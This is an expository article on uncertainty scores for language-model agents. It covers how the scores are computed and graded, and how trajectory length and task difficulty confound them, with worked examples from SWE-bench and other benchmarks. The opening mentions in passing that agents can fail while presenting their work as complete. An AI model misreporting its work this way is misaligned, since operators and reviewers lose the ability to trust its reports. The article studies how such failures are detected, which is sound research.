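# Trajectory length and task difficulty as confounds in agent uncertainty scores

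## What is an agent uncertainty score, and how is it graded?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by issuing commands and reading the result of each before choosing the next. Agents fix software bugs, look up answers on the web and book flights, and they can fail while presenting the work as complete. An agent uncertainty score is a number meant to express how likely an attempt is to fail, and it can be assigned to the whole attempt or to a point within it. With a reliable score, an operator could stop an attempt that is likely to fail, or send only the doubtful results to a human reviewer.

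It is hard to tell whether an uncertainty score is reliable because agents tend to fail more often on harder tasks and in longer attempts. A score that tracks either difficulty or length will appear to predict failure even if it carries no information about the mistakes in a particular attempt.

### A run and its outcome

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems on which researchers test coding agents. One of them, django-10914, comes from a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django used to give uploaded files different access permissions depending on their size. It wrote small files to disk straight from memory, with the system's usual permissions. Large files passed through a temporary file, and on some systems only their owner could read them afterwards. Arshinov reported the inconsistency in *Set default FILE_UPLOAD_PERMISSION to 0o644*, and Django's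 developers fixed it by changing one default setting.

The agent starts with the text of the report and a copy of the code, and works in steps. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a pattern that many later agents follow, in which the model writes a short thought and one command at each step, then receives the computer's output. In SWE-agent, the model can use search commands, a viewer that shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time, and an editor that replaces a range of lines and discards edits with syntax errors. On django-10914, an agent might search for the name of the setting, open the file of defaults, change the line, run some tests and submit.

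A run, or trajectory, is one such attempt from start to finish, recorded step by step. Its length is the number of steps or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a sequence of actions, observations and environment states. Each action depends on the history so far and the latest observation. The run ends when the agent submits an answer, the user ends the conversation, or the environment reaches the goal.

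Most set-ups add a step budget, the largest number of steps a run may take before the software cuts it off. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) allows a coding agent 250 steps, while *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows 30 in a simulated web shop and 50 in a simulated household. Some researchers also cap money or time. When a run exceeds four dollars, *SWE-agent* automatically submits the edits made so far. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) describes a budget of 120 commands and five dollars, after which the graders score whatever file the agent has left. Neither set-up drops overlong runs from the results, so a run cut off by the budget usually enters the data as a long failure.

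Grading the score also requires a success label. For SWE-bench tasks, the label comes from hidden tests, which the graders add to the code only after the agent has stopped, as *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) explains. An agent can therefore pass the tests it wrote itself and still fail the hidden ones. Web research has no tests to run, so a second language model typically compares the final answer with a reference answer.

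Labels of either kind contain errors, and some of the errors come from the task itself. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes another Django task, django-16667, in which very large numbers crash a date field. The hidden tests accept only the output "0-0-0", which does not appear in the bug report. Thirteen of fifteen agents extended the existing error handling in a reasonable way, but none of the fifteen passed. Because the pass rate is zero, the data show the task as maximally difficult, regardless of the quality of the runs.

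### Where the scores come from

The simplest method is to ask the agent for its probability of success, known as verbal confidence. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) does this with one extra question after each run, answered on a scale from 0 to 100. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, require the agent to state its confidence at every step. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, instead ask a second agent built on the same model to estimate the probability before the work starts, at three points during it, and when it can review the finished patch. Uncertainty is one minus the stated probability.

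Token-probability scores use the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words as it wrote them. One such score is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 have a perplexity of 1.11; if the last probability drops to 0.1, perplexity rises to 2.31. This gives one value per step, and these values must be combined into one score for the run. Li and colleagues try six ways, including the mean, the running maximum and the value at the last step. The choice affects how the score depends on the run's length, since a sum grows with every step but a mean may not. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which the providers of many leading models do not consistently give.

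A third family of scores measures agreement between repeated runs, on the theory that an agent that acts differently each time is uncertain. Ma and colleagues run the agent ten times on the same task, find the situations that several runs share, and compute for each situation the fraction of pairs of runs that chose the same action. If five runs open with one command and five with another, 20 of the 45 pairs agree, which gives 0.44. The uncertainty score is one minus a weighted average of these fractions. It requires several finished runs, so it cannot be computed during a first attempt. All ten runs of a task share one score, so Ma and colleagues grade it against whether at least half of the runs succeeded, which is also a task-level label.

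Finally, researchers can train a predictor on past runs with known outcomes. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, compute 48 features from a run's token probabilities and structure, including its step count, and feed them to a logistic regression. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, train on the text of the first few turns, using message lengths, error words, repetition and the variety of tools. They also train probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations at a given step, in case these contain information about the outcome that the text lacks.

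### Grading a score: ranking and calibration

In an example with four runs, an agent states a 90% chance of success on two and 50% on the other two. One of the 90% runs succeeds, and the other three runs fail.

The usual first measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen successful run, with ties counting half. For failed runs $F$, successful runs $S$ and uncertainty scores $u$,

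$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|F|\,|S|}\sum_{i\in F}\sum_{j\in S}\Big(\mathbf{1}[u_i>u_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[u_i=u_j]\Big).$$

The example has three failures and one success, which make three failure-success pairs. In two pairs, the failure had lower confidence than the success, so each counts 1. The third pair is tied and counts 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 2.5/3, or about 0.83. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and scores that perfectly separate failures from successes give 1. An AUROC calculated over runs from many tasks together is called a pooled AUROC.

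AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the agent had stated 9% and 5% in place of 90% and 50%, nothing would change. Calibration concerns the numbers themselves: of all runs with a stated probability of 70%, about 70% should succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $n$ runs into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\big|,$$

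where $n_m$ is the number of runs in bin $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ their success rate and $\text{conf}_m$ their mean stated probability. Here the 90% bin has a success rate of 50%, a gap of 0.4, and the 50% bin has a success rate of zero, a gap of 0.5. ECE is 0.45. The value depends on the bins. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that a different number or spacing of bins can reorder the methods under comparison, and a wide bin lets overconfidence in some runs cancel underconfidence in others.

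The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared distance between the stated probability $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\text{BS}=\frac1n\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2 .$$

The four runs contribute 0.01, 0.81, 0.25 and 0.25, which average 0.33. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate.

We can compare the agent's scores with two alternatives. The first gives every run the base rate, which is the overall success rate in the sample, 25%. The second keeps the agent's ordering but replaces each score with the observed success rate at that score, so 90% becomes 50% and 50% becomes 0%.

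| Forecast for the four runs | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own: 90%, 90%, 50%, 50% | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Constant base rate: 25% for all | 0.50 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Agent's order, corrected numbers: 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.83 | 0 | 0.13 |

The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but cannot identify which runs will fail. It still beats the agent on the Brier score, although the agent's ordering contains information. Lin and colleagues cite a decomposition by Murphy (1973) that splits the Brier score into a calibration penalty, minus a reward for separating likely from unlikely successes, plus a term fixed by the base rate. For the agent, this is 0.205 − 0.0625 + 0.1875 = 0.33. The constant forecast has no penalty and no reward, so only the base-rate term remains. The corrected forecast keeps the agent's reward and removes the penalty, though four runs would be far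 too few to learn such a correction in practice.

Selective prediction uses a ranking of runs by confidence. The operator picks a threshold $\gamma$, accepts every run with confidence of at least $\gamma$ and sends the rest elsewhere. Coverage is the share of runs accepted, and selective risk is the failure rate among them. In the example, accepting every run gives a risk of 75%, while a threshold of 70% halves coverage and lowers risk to 50%. Varying the threshold traces a risk–coverage curve, and the area under it summarises the trade-off between risk and coverage. The agent's own confidence scores and the corrected ones produce the same curve. Lin and colleagues note that the curve doesn't account for the effects of abandoning an agent's run midway, which wastes the work so far and may leave behind changes that can't be undone.

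### Length and difficulty as confounds

All these measures take the score and the outcome and nothing else, which is where the trouble starts. Let $L$ be some third variable, such as the length of the run or the difficulty of the task. $L$ confounds the evaluation if it is related to both the score and the outcome, so that the score predicts failure through $L$. In the extreme case the score $U$ adds nothing once $L$ is known:

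$$P(\text{fail}\mid U,L)=P(\text{fail}\mid L),\quad\text{although } P(\text{fail}\mid U)\text{ still varies with }U.$$

Suppose an agent makes 100 short runs, of which 20 fail, and 100 long runs, of which 80 fail. A warning comes on in 10% of the short runs and 90% of the long ones, and within each group it comes on equally often for failures and successes. Of the 100 runs with a warning, 74 fail; of the 100 without, 26 fail. The AUROC is 0.74 over all 200 runs but 0.50 within each group. The warning looks useful over all the runs only because it comes on more often in long runs, which fail more often. Once we know whether a run is short or long, the warning adds no information about whether it fails. Real scores seldom add nothing, so the practical question is how much a score adds to run length $L$.

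Statisticians often reserve the word "confound" for a common cause. Task difficulty fits that definition because it exists before the first step and can affect both the agent's confidence and its chance of success. Researchers usually measure it by how often the same model fails the task in other runs. Trajectory length fits less well because it is determined during the run. An agent may take many steps because the task needs them, or because it has gone wrong and is repeating itself. In the second case the extra steps are evidence about this run, which would be lost if length were treated purely as a nuisance variable.

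### Two questions

An uncertainty score can estimate whether an agent is likely to fail a task, which depends on the task and the model and which someone could judge before the run begins. It can also estimate whether a particular run is going wrong, which depends on what the agent has done since the run began.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the difference with ten runs each of two Django tasks by the same agent and model. The agent solves django-10914, the file-permission bug, nine times and django-10973 once. A forecast that gives every run of the first task an uncertainty of 0.1 and every run of the second 0.9 is run-blind, meaning it uses nothing from the run itself, yet its AUROC over the twenty runs is 0.90. Within either task, all ten scores tie, so AUROC is 0.50. The forecast would help someone decide which task to attempt, or which to give a stronger model or more computation,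 but not which of ten runs of the same task to stop.

The answer to the second question can be bad even when the task is easy. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* also compares fourteen agents on django-10914, where twelve made the right change to the settings file. SWE-agent with GPT-4o wrote the correct new line too, but put it near the top of the file, in place of an unrelated setting, and left the old line further down, where it overrides the new one. Any forecast based on the task alone would have been favourable and would have missed this error, which was visible in the edit.

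## Why do longer runs fail more often, and when do they not?

Coding agents tend to take more steps when they fail. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared the successful and failed runs of three agents on two sets of coding tasks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite. Failed runs were longer for every agent on both sets, by 12.6% to 82.5%. The gap was largest for OpenHands, which averaged 54 steps on the Verified tasks it solved and 99 on those it failed.

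These averages do not show why failed runs are longer, because the task, the agent's mistakes and the rule for ending a run can all produce the same gap.

### How length and failure become linked

Tasks that need more work are often harder. Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026), in *BABA-Bench*, built 47 simulated cases from a patient advocate's job, such as finding out which insurance plan pays for a walker and then ordering it. For each case, their software found a route that reaches every required outcome without breaking any rules. The longer this route, the less often the 14 models they tested completed the case properly (a rank correlation of −0.69). The software found the routes before any agent ran, so the agents' mistakes can't have affected their length.

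A longer task also gives the agent more opportunities to make a fatal mistake. If the probability of failure is $\varepsilon$ at every step, whatever happened before, then the probability of completing a task of $T$ steps is

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-\varepsilon)^T .$$

With a 2% risk of failure at each step, an agent completes 82% of 10-step tasks, 67% of 20-step tasks and 45% of 40-step tasks. Doubling the length squares the probability of success. Ord proposed such a model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), measuring task length by the time a human would need. He later revised the model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because agents did better on long tasks than a constant risk predicts.

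*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the declining risk may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% risk of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a 50% risk. In the first minute, 30% of runs fail. Most of these are on hard tasks, so easy tasks make up a larger share of the remaining runs, and the average risk falls to 24% in the second minute even though the risk on each task hasn't changed.

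In other data, success falls faster with task length than the constant-risk model predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant risk, it would have solved 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it solved 22.2%. The paper attributes this to agents persisting in an error once they have made it. The long tasks may also have been harder at each step.

Agents sometimes fail long tasks mainly because they don't find a correct route, rather than because their mistakes compound. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models the verified route for each case, the share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. The models still had to carry out the steps, so most of their earlier failures came from not finding the route.

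Mistakes can also make a run longer. Majgaonkar and colleagues describe a bug that made Pylint, a program that checks Python code, ignore the user's list of files to skip. SWE-agent reproduced the bug and reasoned about it correctly, but its first edit made Pylint skip every file. That mistake led to extra steps of debugging and writing new tests, and SWE-agent never solved the task.

Agents can keep working long after a run has become a likely failure. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates the decisive step in each of 47 failed coding runs by continuing the run many times from intermediate points. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through, so most of a typical failed run in this sample came after it. We can't count all of that later work as wasted repair, since a successful agent would also have had work left to do.

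Finally, the rule for ending a run can produce long failures by itself, because an agent that finds the solution can stop, while one that is still looking continues until the budget runs out. *DetourBench* (2026) sets each budget at one and a half times the shortest solution. Of 99 failed runs, 95 used the whole budget. Only 7.6% of their steps were repeated or invalid, so these agents were mostly still examining new material when the budget ran out. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 79% of unresolved runs reached the 90-minute limit.

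The length of such failures depends on the iteration limit the experimenters chose. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) gives a limit of 40 iterations for the agent RepairAgent and 100 for OpenHands. If an agent's failed runs always reached the limit, they would be two and a half times as long with a limit of 100 as with a limit of 40, even though the agent was no worse at the task.

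### Agents that stop too soon

On some tasks, failed runs are short because the agent gives up early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which qwen3.7-max stopped working on a research task after four turns and about 65 seconds. It wrote down a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping and asked for its next instruction. It ran no experiments and scored zero.

In BABA-Bench, agents failed more often by stopping too early than by running out of actions. Of 1,053 runs that missed a required outcome, 744 ended because the agent declared the case finished, and 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. The balance varied greatly between models. All 87 incomplete runs by Gemini 3.7 Flash ended before the limit, while Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs. A warning based on a high step count might therefore suit Inkling but would miss most of Gemini's failures.

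Agents may stop early for reasons other than difficulty. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports that agents ended 65.6% of their runs on the AutoLab benchmark themselves, after using a median of 32% of the budget. They usually stopped after submitting some work, and were more likely to stop if that work had recently improved.

The environment can also end a failed run early. *V-ICAL Bench* (2026) tests agents in video games, where a wrong move can be fatal. Of 1,368 runs by four leading models, 36.7% ended in an early death, 26.8% ended in an early success and 36.5% used up their budget. In two of the games, every run ended in an early death.

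### What run length measures

Run length partly reflects difficulty, because hard tasks need more steps and are more likely to fail. It also partly reflects errors, because a mistake lowers the chance of success and often leads to repairs, which add steps. The stopping rule affects length too, by determining how long an unsuccessful agent continues. Length causes failure most directly when every required step carries a risk. Even then, an optional step, such as running one more test, makes the run longer but may catch a mistake.

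A web agent's runs can become much longer without a clear change in its success rate. In *Back to Basics* (2026), researchers trained an agent on exercises of one or two basic operations. On the longer website tasks in WebArena-Lite, it stopped after a median of 8 steps. The researchers then repeated the training without the final step of each exercise, in which the agent declares that it is done. The new version used its whole budget of 40 actions in 96% of runs. It succeeded in 22.5% of all runs, compared with 20.3% before, a difference well within chance variation (p = 0.44).

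The stopping rule may also explain an exception in a comparison across four benchmarks. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, collected 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks. Failed runs were longer on three of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Mean steps, failed runs | Mean steps, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 5.2 | 2.7 |
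| GAIA | Web research | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 15.8 | 12.6 |
| BFCL | Tool use over several turns | 9.6 | 11.5 |

Fan and colleagues attribute the BFCL result to its strict termination rule, which ends a round of interaction as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool. They also found that the weakest model, Qwen3-4B, tended to stop early on difficult tasks. The table averages over all five models and all the tasks in a benchmark, so it can't separate the effect of a hard task from that of a weak model.

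### Nineteen agents on the same 500 tasks

Separating these effects requires many agents that have attempted the same tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, assembled 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Together, the agents use 14 language models and 8 frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Apart from some missing runs, each agent attempted all 500 tasks once. All the agents solved 29 of the tasks and all failed another 55, which leaves 416 contested tasks that some agents solved and others failed.

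Mehtiyev and Assunção first compared each agent's successful and failed runs across all tasks. Failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14% for OpenHands with GPT-5 and by 112% for SWE-agent with a 32-billion-parameter model. Majgaonkar and colleagues had found the same pattern with three agents.

We can translate the result into the measure used for uncertainty scores. Mehtiyev and Assunção report Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random failed run is longer than a random successful one, minus the chance that it is shorter. If $\delta$ is this difference, then using run length as the uncertainty score gives

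$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1+\delta}{2}.$$

Across agents, the reported values of $\delta$ range from 0.173 to 0.567, which corresponds to an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.78. The step count of a finished run would therefore look like a weak to moderate failure detector.

Task difficulty can explain at least part of why longer runs fail more often. Every agent tended to take more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, with rank correlations between step count and a task's solution rate ranging from −0.13 to −0.57. An agent's failures are concentrated on hard tasks, where even its successful runs may be long.

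Mehtiyev and Assunção then held the task fixed by comparing the mean lengths of successful and failed runs within each contested task. The direction reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks (63%). A difference this consistent is very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁹).

### Simpson's paradox

A small invented example reproduces the reversal. A hasty agent and a careful agent each attempt an easy task and a hard task ten times. The careful agent reads more code and runs more tests, so it takes 20 more steps than the hasty agent on each task, and it succeeds more often. Both agents take 10 more steps on the hard task than on the easy one.

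| Agent | Task | Steps in every run | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | Easy | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Hasty | Hard | 30 | 1 | 9 |
| Careful | Easy | 40 | 9 | 1 |
| Careful | Hard | 50 | 5 | 5 |

Within each row, successful and failed runs have exactly the same length. Once we know the agent and the task, the number of steps therefore tells us nothing about the outcome. Yet length appears to matter in every comparison that combines rows:

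| Runs compared | Mean steps, successful runs | Mean steps, failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty agent, both tasks | 21.7 | 26.4 |
| Careful agent, both tasks | 43.6 | 48.3 |
| Easy task, both agents | 32.9 | 23.3 |
| Hard task, both agents | 46.7 | 37.1 |
| All 40 runs | 37.0 | 33.0 |

Simpson's paradox occurs when a relation that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. Here, each agent's failed runs are about five steps longer than its successful ones. Over all 40 runs, however, failed runs are four steps shorter, because the hasty agent, whose runs are all fairly short, accounts for 14 of the 20 failures.

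The same thing happens within a single task. On the easy task, the hasty agent produced five of the six failures and the careful agent produced nine of the fourteen successes, so comparing failures with successes largely compares the hasty agent with the careful one. Holding the task fixed removes the effect of difficulty, but the comparison now reflects differences in the agents' ability.

The real agents differ in a similar way. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents with higher success rates tended to wait longer before their first edit (a correlation of 0.68) and to spend a larger share of their steps on testing (0.50). Both habits could make their runs longer. The result for contested tasks may therefore mean only that more capable agents work more thoroughly, so it doesn't show that a given agent would succeed more often if it took more steps.

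Removing both influences requires repeated runs by the same model on the same task. Mehtiyev and Assunção have only one run per agent and task, but Vasudevan and colleagues have repeated runs. Among their runs that reached every required outcome, those that broke a rule averaged 80 steps and those that broke none averaged 56. This 24-step gap shrank to 6 when they compared runs by the same model on the same case.

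### Token use

A run's token count can grow much faster than its step count. In many agents, the model rereads the whole history at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the model will have read 210,000 tokens after 20 steps and 820,000 after 40, nearly four times as many.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured token use in OpenHands with eight language models, each of which attempted every SWE-bench Verified task four times. Tasks that used more tokens had lower success rates. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks they all failed than on the 230 they all solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2.

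Token use is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for people. Software developers estimated how long each task would take a professional, and the rank correlation between these estimates and token use was 0.32. Of the tasks the developers expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Token use also depends on how a task is worded, and *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that more careful specification can substantially reduce it on some tasks.

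As with steps, whether higher token use goes with failure or success depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Agents fail more often on tasks that take more tokens. Models that use more tokens generally succeed more often, although Kimi-K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest success rate. Bai and colleagues also compared each model's four runs on the same task, where the run with the most tokens used about twice as many as the run with the fewest, on average. The success rate rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the run with the second fewest, then levelled off. The runs that used more tokens contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files.

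## How does run length get into an uncertainty score?

A score can depend on run length even if its formula contains no step count. Some ways of combining step values into one score give a 50-step run a higher uncertainty than a 5-step run even when all the steps are equally good.

### Sums, products and extremes

Let $c_t$ be the agent's confidence at step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps, and let $u_t=-\log c_t$ be the uncertainty at that step. To see the effect of the formula alone, suppose the values of $u_t$ in short and long runs are independent draws from the same distribution.

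The sum of the $u_t$ then grows in proportion to $T$. Oh and colleagues derive this sum from the chain rule of probability. The probability of a sequence of actions is the product of each action's probability given the actions before it, so a longer sequence is less probable simply because it contains more choices. The negative logarithm of this product is a sum over steps.

Multiplying the step confidences ranks runs in the same order, because

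$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} c_t=\exp\Big(-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t\Big).$$

If every step has a confidence of 0.95, the product of the step confidences is 0.774 after 5 steps, 0.358 after 20 and 0.077 after 50. The product up to the current step, called the prefix product, can never rise during a run. If the agent makes a doubtful edit and then repairs it, the repair usually lowers the prefix product further.

This decline is correct if the task requires completing several independent subgoals and each $c_t$ is the true probability of getting one of them right, as Zhang and colleagues assume in a simple model. But step confidence often measures something else. Oh and colleagues point out that an agent may be uncertain at a step because several actions would work equally well. If an agent chose between two equally good search commands ten times, with a confidence of 0.5 each time, the product would be about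 0.001 even though it had made no mistakes.

The maximum step uncertainty also tends to rise with $T$, because a longer run has more chances to include an extreme value. If $F(x)$ is the chance that one step value is at most $x$, the chance that all $T$ values are at most $x$ is $F(x)^T$, which shrinks as $T$ grows. For values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected maximum is $T/(T+1)$. The minimum step confidence falls in the same way, with an expected value of $1/(T+1)$.

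| Formula | Step values | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of negative log confidences | All confidences 0.95 | 0.26 | 1.03 | 2.56 |
| Product of confidences | All confidences 0.95 | 0.774 | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| Mean confidence | All confidences 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Expected maximum uncertainty | Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.833 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| Expected minimum confidence | Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.167 | 0.048 | 0.020 |
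| Expected last-step confidence | Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

We can also work out how well the maximum would predict failure from length alone. Take a failed run of $T_F$ steps and a successful run of $T_S$ steps, and fill both with random step values. The largest of the $T_F+T_S$ values is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it belongs to the failed run is

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{T_F}{T_F+T_S}.$$

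If every OpenHands run on SWE-bench Verified had the average length for its outcome (99 steps for failures and 54 for successes), an uncertainty score equal to the maximum of one random number per step would have an AUROC of 0.65 for predicting failure. On the tool-use benchmark BFCL, where failed runs were shorter, the same calculation gives 0.45, so a score that grows with length would tend to be higher for successful runs than for failed ones.

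The last step's value doesn't depend on $T$ under these assumptions, but short and long runs may end with different kinds of steps, because a finished run ends with a submission while a run that hits its step budget ends partway through the work.

If learned weights add up to 1, the expected score stays constant as $T$ grows, but if nothing limits their total, it can rise. A trained predictor may still depend on length when the step count is not one of its inputs. If it receives both the sum and the mean of the step values, it can recover the step count by dividing the sum by the mean.

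### Does dividing by length solve the problem?

Dividing the sum by $T$ gives the mean, whose expected value doesn't change with length. The drawback is that one decisive error in a long run then has little effect on the score. Suppose that the uncertainty is 0.05 at every step except one, where the agent makes a fatal mistake and the uncertainty is 0.90:

| Formula | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | No mistake, any length |
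|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.22 | 0.093 | 0.067 | 0.05 |
| Root mean square | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

An error that raises the uncertainty of one step by $d$ raises the mean over $T$ steps by only $d/T$. An uneventful five-step run with an uncertainty of 0.07 at every step would therefore have a higher mean uncertainty than the 50-step run with the fatal mistake.

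The mistake is also harder to detect among long runs of equal length. If step values vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the mean varies with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, so the mistake shifts it by

$$\frac{d/T}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}}=\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}$$

standard deviations. With $d=0.85$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the shift is 3.8 standard deviations in a 5-step run and 1.2 in a 50-step run. The sum has the same weakness, since it ranks runs of equal length exactly as the mean does.

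Length also affects how much the mean step uncertainty varies between runs. If step uncertainties are uniform between 0 and 1, the mean exceeds 0.6 in 22.5% of 5-step runs but in only about 0.7% of 50-step runs. A warning set at 0.6 would go off far more often in short runs, even though their steps are no more uncertain on average.

Dividing by run length also can't remove an effect of length on the step values themselves. Oh and colleagues argue that verbal confidence becomes increasingly inflated as the agent's history grows and fills with noisy observations. They also averaged token-based uncertainty over the course of customer-service runs. In the telecom tasks, it fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones, which is the opposite of what would help detect failure. The mean negative log-probability had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.65 for two models in two domains,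 so removing the growth with length isn't enough to produce a good score.

### How published methods handle length

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, use a weighted root mean square of the step uncertainties $U_i$:

$$U_{\text{agent}}=\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}(W_iU_i)^2}.$$

If every product $W_iU_i$ equals $a$, the score is $a$ for a run of any length, so the formula doesn't build in an effect of length. Each $U_i$ is an average over the tokens in a step, so a step doesn't get more weight for having more tokens. A root mean square also dilutes a single error less than a plain mean does, as the table above illustrates.

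Length could still affect the score through the weights. In the simpler version of SAUP, $W_i$ is the sum of the distance between the question and the whole record of the run so far and the distance between the latest action and its result. The record gets longer at every step, and its distance from the question may grow with it. In the other version, a model trained on labelled examples uses the distances to estimate how far the run has deviated from a correct path.

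In *UProp*, Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) add the uncertainty that a step inherits from earlier decisions. They sample several possible decisions at each step, continue with one, and repeat this until the run ends. A step inherits more uncertainty if the sampled alternatives at earlier steps differed widely. Step $t$ has one inherited term for each of the $t-1$ steps before it, so a run of $T$ steps has $T(T-1)/2$ such terms. A 5-step run has 10 and a 50-step run has 1,225. Without a correction, the total could grow with the square of the run's length.

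Duan and colleagues call this growth "Step Length Bias" and divide the total by a normalising term. Write $I_t$ for a step's own uncertainty and $E_t$ for what it inherits. For one sampled run, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_t (I_t+E_t)}{\sum_t (1+E_t/I_t)}=\frac{\sum_t \sigma_t I_t}{\sum_t \sigma_t},\qquad \sigma_t=1+\frac{E_t}{I_t}.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted mean of the steps' own uncertainties. If $I_t$ is the same at every step, the score equals that value regardless of run length or how much uncertainty the steps inherit. Inherited uncertainty affects only the weights, and it tends to shift weight towards later steps. If every inherited term is as large as the step's own uncertainty, the second half of a 20-step run gets 74% of the weight.

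Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, reject averaging because a single episode, such as a loop or an incoherent use of a tool, can ruin a whole conversation. Their risk for a step is the largest of four signals: surprise at the content words, repetition of recent messages, a mismatch between a tool call and its result, and a mismatch between the agent's message and the user's reply. With the step risks sorted so that $r_{(1)}$ is the largest, the score for the run is

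$$(1-w)\,\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}r_{(i)}+w\,r_{(1)},\qquad K=\max(1,\lfloor kT\rfloor),$$

where $k$ is the fraction of steps that counts as the tail and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1.

TRACER does not take step count as an input, but length still affects its score through the extreme values. If $k$ is 10%, then $K$ is 1 for every run shorter than 20 steps, and the score is the highest step risk. For uniform random step risks, the expected tail mean is 0.83 at 5 steps, 0.93 at 20 and 0.94 at 50, then levels off at 0.95, while the expected maximum keeps approaching 1. Length therefore affects the score most among short runs.

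Tayebati and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the probability of failure that contains $K$ times the tail mean. The bound rises with length because every risky step is another chance to fail, but the score leaves out $K$. They also compared taking the largest of the four signals with three other ways of combining them, and the largest signal gave the best AUROC in all nine combinations of model and domain. This experiment varied only how signals combine within a step, so it doesn't measure how much of the AUROC comes from taking extremes over more steps.

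*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) links each agent step to the earlier steps it depends on, for instance because it repeats them or responds to an error. The step inherits a weighted average of the uncertainty at those earlier steps, which doesn't grow merely because more steps are averaged. But with the default settings, the paper's method, RUPA, adds the whole average to the step's own uncertainty and passes the total on to later steps. If the formula is applied as written, a chain of steps that each have their own uncertainty of $a$ would score $a$ at the first step, $2a$ at the second and between $2a$ and $3a$ at the third.

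RUPA carries information that token entropy lacks. Among GAIA benchmark runs with similarly low entropy, its AUROC was still about 0.85. Measuring its AUROC among runs of similar length would test whether it also adds information beyond the step count.

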